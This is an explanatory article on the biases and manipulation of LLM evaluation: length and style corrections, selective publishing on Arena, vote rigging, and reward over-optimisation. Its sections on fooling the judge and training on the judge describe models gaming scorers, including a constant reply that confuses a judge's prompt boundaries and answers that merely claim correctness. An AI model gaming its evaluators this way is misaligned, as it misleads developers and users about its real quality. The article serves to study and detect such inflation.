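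A rubric for each prompt can use more specific criteria and better weights. For the colleague question, "suggests raising it privately" is easier to apply consistently than "is helpful". Writing these rubrics by hand is slow, but a language model can generate them, ideally before anyone has seen the answers. However, a generated rubric can hide the preferences of the model that wrote it. A model that would recommend a private talk may write that into the criteria, and then even an impartial judge applying the rubric will mark down the answer about keeping a record. It makes sense to have a model that isn't being tested write the rubric, and to have a person review the criteria and weights. Reviewing them takes much less time than writing them, and reviewers can add what the model overlooked.

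Arena's AutoEval, launched on July 30, 2026, uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena's own votes instead of a prompted judge. To rate a new model, Arena samples real prompts and answers from its site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then scores both answers to each prompt, and Arena converts the difference into a fractional vote (0.69 to 0.31 for the earlier reward gap of 0.8). Arena combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates scores in the usual way. This takes less than an hour, and the leaderboard labels the resulting scores "AutoEval".

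Arena reports that its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The difference is greatest on hard prompts with two strong answers. General-purpose judges have trouble choosing between such answers, while the reward model has learned what Arena's voters tend to prefer.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation with the scores from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15 points. These are small differences, since a 15-point gap means that the stronger model wins only about 52% of battles. AutoEval can detect them because random mistakes on individual prompts largely cancel out over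 many prompts. The test on later models is also stronger evidence than a high correlation on models in the reward model's training data.

Still, AutoEval inherits the flaws in the votes. If voters miss a confident factual error, a reward model trained on their choices will fail to penalize it too. Tastes also change and models improve, so Arena trains AutoEval on recent votes as well as old ones. And developers would be tempted to train their models against a reward model that predicts votes this well, but its scores would then no longer be an independent check.

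## Separating length and style from content

Agreement between judges from unrelated model families doesn't rule out a shared preference for long answers, which people often have too. If training makes a model's answers longer, its win rate may rise even though their content is no better. AlpacaEval and Arena therefore publish scores that estimate how well a model would have done without its advantage in length. Arena's scores can also adjust for formatting.

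### How much of the gain is length?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to factual questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, the paper sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% for everyday conversations and 53% for technical questions.

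Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only the length of the answer. On WebGPT, judge models preferred the result to the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. This suggests that most of RLHF's gain could come from rewarding length. But training on length must have changed something else as well, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer answers (141 tokens against 118), and these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training also made the answers more descriptive.

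The models in that study are obsolete, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on ratings people gave in 2023. In September 2025, 530 of the same people compared the trained and original models without knowing which was which. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, even though the models that wrote the training answers had instructions to stay under 50 words.

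Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a response being chosen. At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The model trained on everyone's pooled ratings had 1.31 times the original model's odds of being chosen, and the personalised model had 1.46 times. Length could therefore explain most of the pooled model's gain and a little over half of the personalised model's. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length themselves, the personalised model kept a significant lead, while the pooled model's lead shrank much more.

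Rubrics don't remove the incentive to write more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to meeting those that required something to be absent. The swollen-ankle rubric from earlier has three criteria for presence and one for absence, so a model could raise its score by mentioning everything a physician might look for. The study shows only a correlation, but this mechanism is plausible.

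Models' answers have also become longer in general. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2 times a year for models without extended reasoning. Some of that extra text may be useful. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured padding by using prompts that need only a few words in reply, such as "Who wrote 1984?", and counting the characters beyond a minimal answer. Among 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were only slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21). GPT-3.5 Turbo added the least, about 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 added 87. The differences between models were much larger than the trend, so models can become more capable without adding more padding.

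People still tend to choose the longer answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a site where people vote on answers from models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In medical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were systematically longer but often no better on the criteria that matter most for safety.

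Judge models vary in how strongly they favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while the preferences of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were about 2 points weaker. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's length bias before deciding how to correct it.

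### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval originally had no correction for length because people showed similar biases in the data its designers analysed. Once it had a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the bias far more than would happen in ordinary use. The simplest way was to change the prompt. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and when they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

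Their correction uses a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability:

P(tested model wins) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term)

The model term is the difference in general strength between the tested model and the baseline. The prompt term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder for the baseline than others, and that models differ in how much they benefit from this. The length term is

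φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

where φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The function tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gives 0.76, and one two standard deviations longer gives 0.96.

Dubois and colleagues estimate each prompt's difficulty once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining parameters separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probability of a win over the 805 prompts.

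Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −0.2 on one prompt, which we can call the quality term. The tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ is 0.79, so the length term is 0.79 × 0.76 = 0.6. The two win rates are then

raw: σ(−0.2 + 0.6) = σ(0.4) = 60%

controlled: σ(−0.2) = 45%

If every prompt were like this one, the model would rank above the baseline on the raw leaderboard and below it on the controlled one.

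The correction made the prompting trick much less effective. GPT-4 Turbo's controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% when prompted for concise answers to 51.6% when prompted for detailed ones. The correction also rearranged the leaderboard of March 2024. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Three open models tuned on preference data, whose answers were all longer than the baseline's, each fell eight places.

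### Arena's controls for style and tone

*Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by LMSYS, which then ran Arena, applies the same idea to people's votes. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens, and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum, then rescales the result. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena fits one set of style coefficients for all models.

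Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling puts the features in standard deviations, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would beat an equally strong rival 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale. If its answer instead had one standard deviation more lists, it would win less than 51% of the time.

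These coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. Without length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers also tend to contain more lists. The ranks changed as follows, with ties sharing a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
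| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up 14 places apart after the control. Similar controls also changed the rankings of models from 2025. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth with a control for length, and GPT-5 Chat took first place. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth with a control for formatting alone, because it often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists.

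In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the controls to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive, based on the answering model's writing rather than the user's topic. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

Very negative answers also did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Arena attributes this to some users asking models to insult them for fun and preferring the one that does.

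These win rates don't isolate the effect of tone, because the cheerful answers may also have been longer or come from better models. The regression separates some of these effects. When it included only tone and emoji, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.042. This fell to 0.029 when LMArena added length and formatting, so about a third of the apparent effect of a very positive tone came from those features. Length again had by far the largest coefficient (0.238), and the number of emoji made almost no difference.

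With all these controls, Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick also dropped, which fits LMArena's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised it for human preference.

### Style Outweighs Substance

A judge can also give too much weight to style in ways that word counts and lists don't capture. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judge models to rate answers to Arena-Hard's prompts on five criteria and overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with overall scores across the tested models was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

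However, a correlation of almost exactly 1 is suspicious. The same judge gave both scores, and "style" is vague enough that the style score may just repeat the overall score. Correctness also correlated highly with the overall score, so these figures don't show that judges ignored it.

In a second, more direct test, Feuer and colleagues took their best-scoring model's answers, added one kind of fault at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the answers sarcastic cut the score by 96%, and compressing them as much as possible cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%.

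This is strong evidence that the judge failed to detect serious errors or gave them too little weight. It doesn't show exactly how the judge weighs truth against tone, because the sarcastic version changed the whole answer while the wrong version changed one fact. Sarcasm also makes advice less useful, so some penalty is reasonable. But a judge that barely lowers its score when an answer reverses an important fact is clearly unsuitable for evaluating medical advice, for example.

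To see whether higher judge scores came with other improvements, the team assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. Its questions, about 152,000 in total, cover knowledge, instruction following and safety. The team used it to test three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different set of example answers, before and after DPO.

| Example answers | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
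|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rose substantially, while knowledge scores fell slightly each time. Changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error, about ±3.5 points. Safety clearly improved only for Magpie, which also had the largest gain on Arena-Hard.

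Feuer and colleagues' results support the conclusion that a large gain on Arena-Hard can come with little or no gain elsewhere, but not their broader conclusion that judges' preferences do not correlate with these concrete measures. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench, a set of questions with known answers. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to very strong. The researchers caution that they tested only one judge-based benchmark, and that a different judge or prompt might give different results. They used DPO with a single preference dataset, so the loss of knowledge may not be typical of preference training.

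### Testing the correction

All these regressions use existing votes or verdicts, so their estimates of the effect of length can include the effects of whatever tends to come with it. Suppose one answer about a swollen ankle recommends rest and ice, and another adds that anyone who can't take four steps needs an X-ray. Voters may prefer the second because of the extra advice. If longer answers often win for this reason, the length term will include the benefit of the extra advice, and setting that term to zero will remove credit the better answer deserved.

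LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. In data from Kirk and colleagues, specific answers tended to be longer, and specificity was the strongest predictor of people's ratings among the measured traits, even after adjusting for length. A regression that included length but not specificity would therefore attribute some of specificity's effect to length.

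Controlling for more features can remove more of the real differences in quality between models. On Scale AI's site, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from second to seventh. But the model is slow because it reasons, so if the reasoning improved its answers, the control would also remove some of that improvement from its score.

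Experiments that deliberately change the length of responses provide better evidence. In the test with concise and detailed prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate still fell by eight points when the model was told to be concise. The length correction may have been too weak, or the short answers may have left out something useful.

To separate these possibilities, Soumik created 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts, and other pairs in which the longer answer was more complete. Claude tended to mark down the padded answers, but picked the more complete answer 96% of the time. When such a judge prefers a model's longer answers, they probably won because of their content, so a length correction could easily be unfair to that model.

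Some reward models now penalise length itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and wordy versions of correct answers to maths questions. An older reward model scored the wordy versions higher, while some recent ones overcorrected and scored them lower.

An average can hide this kind of overcorrection. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. The method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all AlpacaEval prompts together. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them the new bias was stronger than the original. Evaluators should therefore check for length bias within prompts as well as across the whole benchmark.

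A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness, so the controlled win rate was 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty for large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model's weakness before it attributes them to length. The controlled win rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Anyone who looked at the answers would notice the trick, which is a good reason to publish them along with the scores.

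Models can also exploit features that nobody measures, which is harder to notice. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty for every token it wrote. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

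Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure had moved from length to confidence, because cutting words discourages a model from expressing doubt. This is plausible, although some of the lost accuracy may have come from giving the model less room to work out its answer. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on reducing biases in preference training reported enough about other features to rule out a similar shift. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's answers.

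Arena's voters also respond to uncontrolled features. Andy Liu (2026) used 11 features, including paragraph count and sentence length, to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena votes without looking at what the answers said. The prediction ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, and 58.5% of the time when the two models had similar overall win rates. In those close contests, word count mattered much less, and paragraphs and bullet points mattered more. Liu concludes that the top of the leaderboard has become a "beauty pageant", but 58.5% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The better organised answer may also be the better answer, even when the two models are equally strong overall.

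The designers mainly reply that the same regression can include more features. Arena has since added tone, and it uses the same method for the position and same-company biases mentioned earlier. Controlling for position is easy to justify, because being on the left can't make an answer better. It is harder to justify for tone, since someone who is upset may need a kind reply. LMSYS accepts that choosing features is partly a matter of interpretation, and in 2024 it planned randomised trials to measure their effects properly.

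The effects of style also differ between uses. In August 2025, Arena made scores without style control the default on its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Dubois and colleagues warn that they tested their method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions.

Someone comparing two versions of a model should therefore report the raw and controlled win rates together, along with the average length of each version's answers. If the two win rates lead to different conclusions, a small experiment can show why. Editors cut repetition from a random sample of the longer answers without removing any advice, and new raters compare the edited answers with the other version's. If the new version's win rate falls from 60% to 53% after editing, about seven of its ten points above an even split came from padding. If it stays at 60%, the extra length was probably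 useful content, and the controlled score was too harsh.

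## Detecting inflated scores

A score can also rise without better answers because a developer selects, tunes or trains a model with the benchmark in view. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge model's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything the judge consistently rewards apart from quality, such as length or flattery, and noise is chance error. The same sum applies to scores from human votes. Testing many variants and publishing the best one inflates scores through noise, while the other causes in the table inflate them through bias or by corrupting the scoring itself.

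| Cause | What raises the score | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | luck, when a developer publishes the best of many variants | the score drops as new votes come in |
| Tuning to the audience | habits that these voters like | the score holds up with the same voters but drops with others, or with style control |
| Exploiting the judge or the vote count | text that confuses the judge, or dishonest votes | people who read the answers disagree with the result |
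| Training on the judge | the judge's own mistakes and tastes | the training judge's score keeps rising while an independent one stalls or falls |

### Publishing the best of many variants

Suppose a company has ten equally good variants of a model, and each variant's Arena score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched rivals. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant's score will be about 15 points too high on average. The expected error is 6 points with two variants, 19 with 20, and 22 with 50.

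Usually the variants also differ a little in strength. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will appear about 22 points above the average. About 11 of those points will be real, and the other 11 will disappear when the variant is scored on new votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that large companies were testing this way on Arena. They analysed records of about 2 million battles and 243 models, and sampled battles from the site to identify models with anonymous names. From January to March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The companies saw the scores and could choose which model to release. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, and the paper discloses that Cohere had submitted its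 own models to compete on Arena.

To measure the benefit, the team entered one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is noise. This is right, since two copies measured this precisely would differ by about 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

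The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, though a summary in the same paper gives 100 points from ten. LMArena objected that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If that means 3,000 votes per variant, the bell-curve calculation gives 14 points, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. LMArena's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck, but it excludes real differences between variants, which would make the total gain from choosing the top scorer larger.

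LMArena added that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly depends on how many arrive and whether the old votes still count. If the old votes do count, an error of 15 points falls to 7.5 once the model has as many new votes as old ones, and to 1.5 only when it has nine times as many.

### Unequal access to votes

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the small company Reka reached at most 3.3%. The site had effectively retired 205 models by almost never showing them, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

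Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because people ask similar things. In data that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much Arena data could help, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of three mixtures of examples and compared the resulting models with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

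| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (a relative gain of 112%), while the MMLU score didn't improve. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on Arena itself. The MMLU comparison is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because training on Arena examples could easily make a model better at answering open-ended questions in general without teaching it any facts, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure that. New open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have tested overfitting better. Still, the result shows that two models can differ by 26 points on Arena-Hard only because one trained on more Arena data.

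LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may test private variants, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It said large companies submit more models because they build more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew they could ask.

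Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, its model's score was "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived. In September 2025, according to Arena's changelog, the site began marking every model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

Arena's April 2026 policy still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and the policy does neither. The leaderboard has also become harder for outsiders to check, because the May 2025 policy promised to release all the votes behind it from July of that year, while the April 2026 policy promises only a fraction of the data.

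### Tuning to the voters

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1,417, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. As Willison notes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd once Arena had tested it, according to The Decoder (2025).

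LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. Willison quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made its customisation clearer and that the site was updating its own policies. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation, that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*).

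The drop from 2nd to 32nd place probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Luck may also have contributed, since Meta had been testing 27 variants. Collecting new votes can expose a score inflated by selection alone, but it would not have exposed this one if voters really liked the experimental model's manner.

Style control would have helped only a little. It moved the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the released version, though the comparison is loose because the released version was ranked without style control. The ranks alone don't show whether Meta changed something that the control doesn't measure, such as tone, or whether the experimental version gave better answers to Arena's prompts.

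In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators defended the general practice, calling it positive if testing and data help developers optimise for millions of people's preferences. The argument is fair when voters want the same things as the model's eventual users and those users get the same model. It is weaker if voters reward confident errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, because tuning would then produce more such errors.

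Training on votes can raise a model's leaderboard rank. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rubric rewards, and that one of them reached second place among text-to-image models. This doesn't show that text models would gain as much, since voters judge text on different things. But a high rank for a model trained on votes partly reflects how well its developer has learned the voters' tastes.

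### Fooling the judge

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same useless text. It still had a 76.9% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2, or 86.5% with length control. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench's first turn, slightly above the best verified models of the time.

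The constant reply that succeeded imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions. A judge model receives the instructions, the prompt and both answers as one long text, and it has to identify where each part ends. The reply caused GPT-4 Turbo to misidentify these boundaries and judge a fake comparison in place of the real one. Constant replies that merely praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons. An automatic search made the successful reply more effective using a separate public set of prompts, so keeping a benchmark's prompts secret would not have prevented the attack.

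The length correction made the inflation worse, raising the short reply's win rate by almost ten points. It had a similar effect on the GPT-4 answers that Dubois and colleagues cut to a few characters.

This reply is obviously not a good answer, and the researchers presented it as a proof of concept. They raise but don't test the more worrying possibility that someone could hide the same kind of trick inside normal-looking answers.

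There seems to be no published test of the original reply on judges from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may well be harder to confuse in this way, but they still accept other kinds of empty assurance. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, a judge gave high marks to answers that claimed to be correct without supplying what the rubric asked for. The answers averaged 0.83 until a judge told not to reward such claims alone regraded them. The stricter judge also had to quote the passage that met each criterion, which makes an empty claim easier to spot.

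That result differs from the failure of self-praise in 2024. One likely reason is that a pairwise judge sees a real answer beside the empty one, while a rubric judge sees only the empty one. Training also tries many wordings and keeps those that work.

### Rigging the votes

People can cheat a human leaderboard more directly by voting dishonestly. Someone who can recognise a model from its writing could vote for it whenever it appears. This is slow, because Chatbot Arena had over 190 models and each appeared in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 battles for a low-ranked model and 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

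A much more efficient method is to rig votes between other models as well. A Bradley–Terry fit connects all the scores, so these votes can also change the target's rank, for example by lowering a rival just above it. In simulations that started with 1.7 million real votes, adding a few hundred well-chosen ones was enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, rigged votes moved a small Microsoft model up 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved it up only one.

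The team ran these tests on a copy of the data and had warned Arena in September 2024. The study shows that the scoring method is vulnerable but gives no evidence that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard. An attacker would also have to get past the defences listed in LMArena's 2025 policy, which are bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and a delay before publishing scores so that staff can step in. These should stop crude attacks, but a few hundred votes spread over many addresses and days would be hard to tell from honest disagreement. A company that suspects rigging can collect votes on the same models from raters it recruits and see whether the ranking holds.

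### Training on the judge

Reward over-optimisation needs no intention to cheat, because training finds whatever earns a high score, including the judge's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured score inflation before it was practical to collect enough human votes. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

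They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured how far either method had moved the model from its starting point by averaging ln(new probability / starting probability) over its answers, the same quantity that the RLHF penalty limits. With d as the square root of this average, the gold score closely followed

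best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. For best-of-n sampling, the average is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
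| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The proxy's score would keep rising down the whole table, but real quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which here is 43 answers. With 60,000 answers, most of the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the result for 60,000. That is a much harder test than fitting a curve to existing data.

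Random noise alone can't explain the fall in answer quality. Choosing the best of several variants on noisy scores gives a smaller gain than it appears to, but the chosen variant is still better than average if the variants really differ. Gao and colleagues show that a proxy with only this simple random error would likewise reduce the gains without ever making the answers worse. The fall must therefore involve another kind of error, which plausibly comes from the drift into unfamiliar text that the RLHF penalty is meant to limit.

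Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. Penalising distance from the starting model acted much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at the same distance. (Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.)

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the fit was good there too. Adding a length correction to the training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

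In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance the model may move, before taking the square root. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so moving further without more data brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) from 2.6 to 3.7, so a thousand times the data allows a gain only about 40% larger.

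The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons on Arena prompts (R² of 97% to 99%), but the gold standard was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters. The researchers liken the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws. A company does the same when it picks the best of its private variants.

### The same curve with rubrics

Rubrics give a judge more specific instructions, but training on them can produce the same rise and fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to HealthBench's hardest prompts. The two judges' scores rose together until about step 240, when the score from Claude peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the score from GPT-4o mini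 had climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude had fallen to about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The size of the gap is weak evidence of inflation, because Claude may just be a harsher marker. The scores moving in opposite directions is more informative, because a constant difference in harshness can't cause that. Claude's error could still grow during training, for example if it increasingly marks down a style that readers would accept.

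The proposed remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same shortcut every time. This raised Claude's average score late in training by 1 to 2 points on medicine and 6 to 7 on science. The remedy is only partial, because the science scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks. A developer with a second judge could do better by stopping training at the peak. On science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, while the best run with ignored criteria averaged 57.4% late in training.

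A stronger training judge also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the judge in medical training, the share of these criteria that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

But even an accurate judge can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the stronger judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the panel judged the answers as a whole without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something,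 so the training did little to discourage doubtful or irrelevant material.

### Checks before trusting a gain

The most useful check on training is a held-out judge, one that played no part in training or choosing the model. It should come from a different model family, because of self-preference and preference leakage, and it should grade some answers without the training rubric. Running it at regular intervals costs more than running it once at the end, but shows when to stop training. If every outside judge is too expensive, the rubric study suggests a substitute. The developer has the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measures how likely the model would be to write the same answers without it, relative to the likelihood with it. In all four main runs, this relative likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

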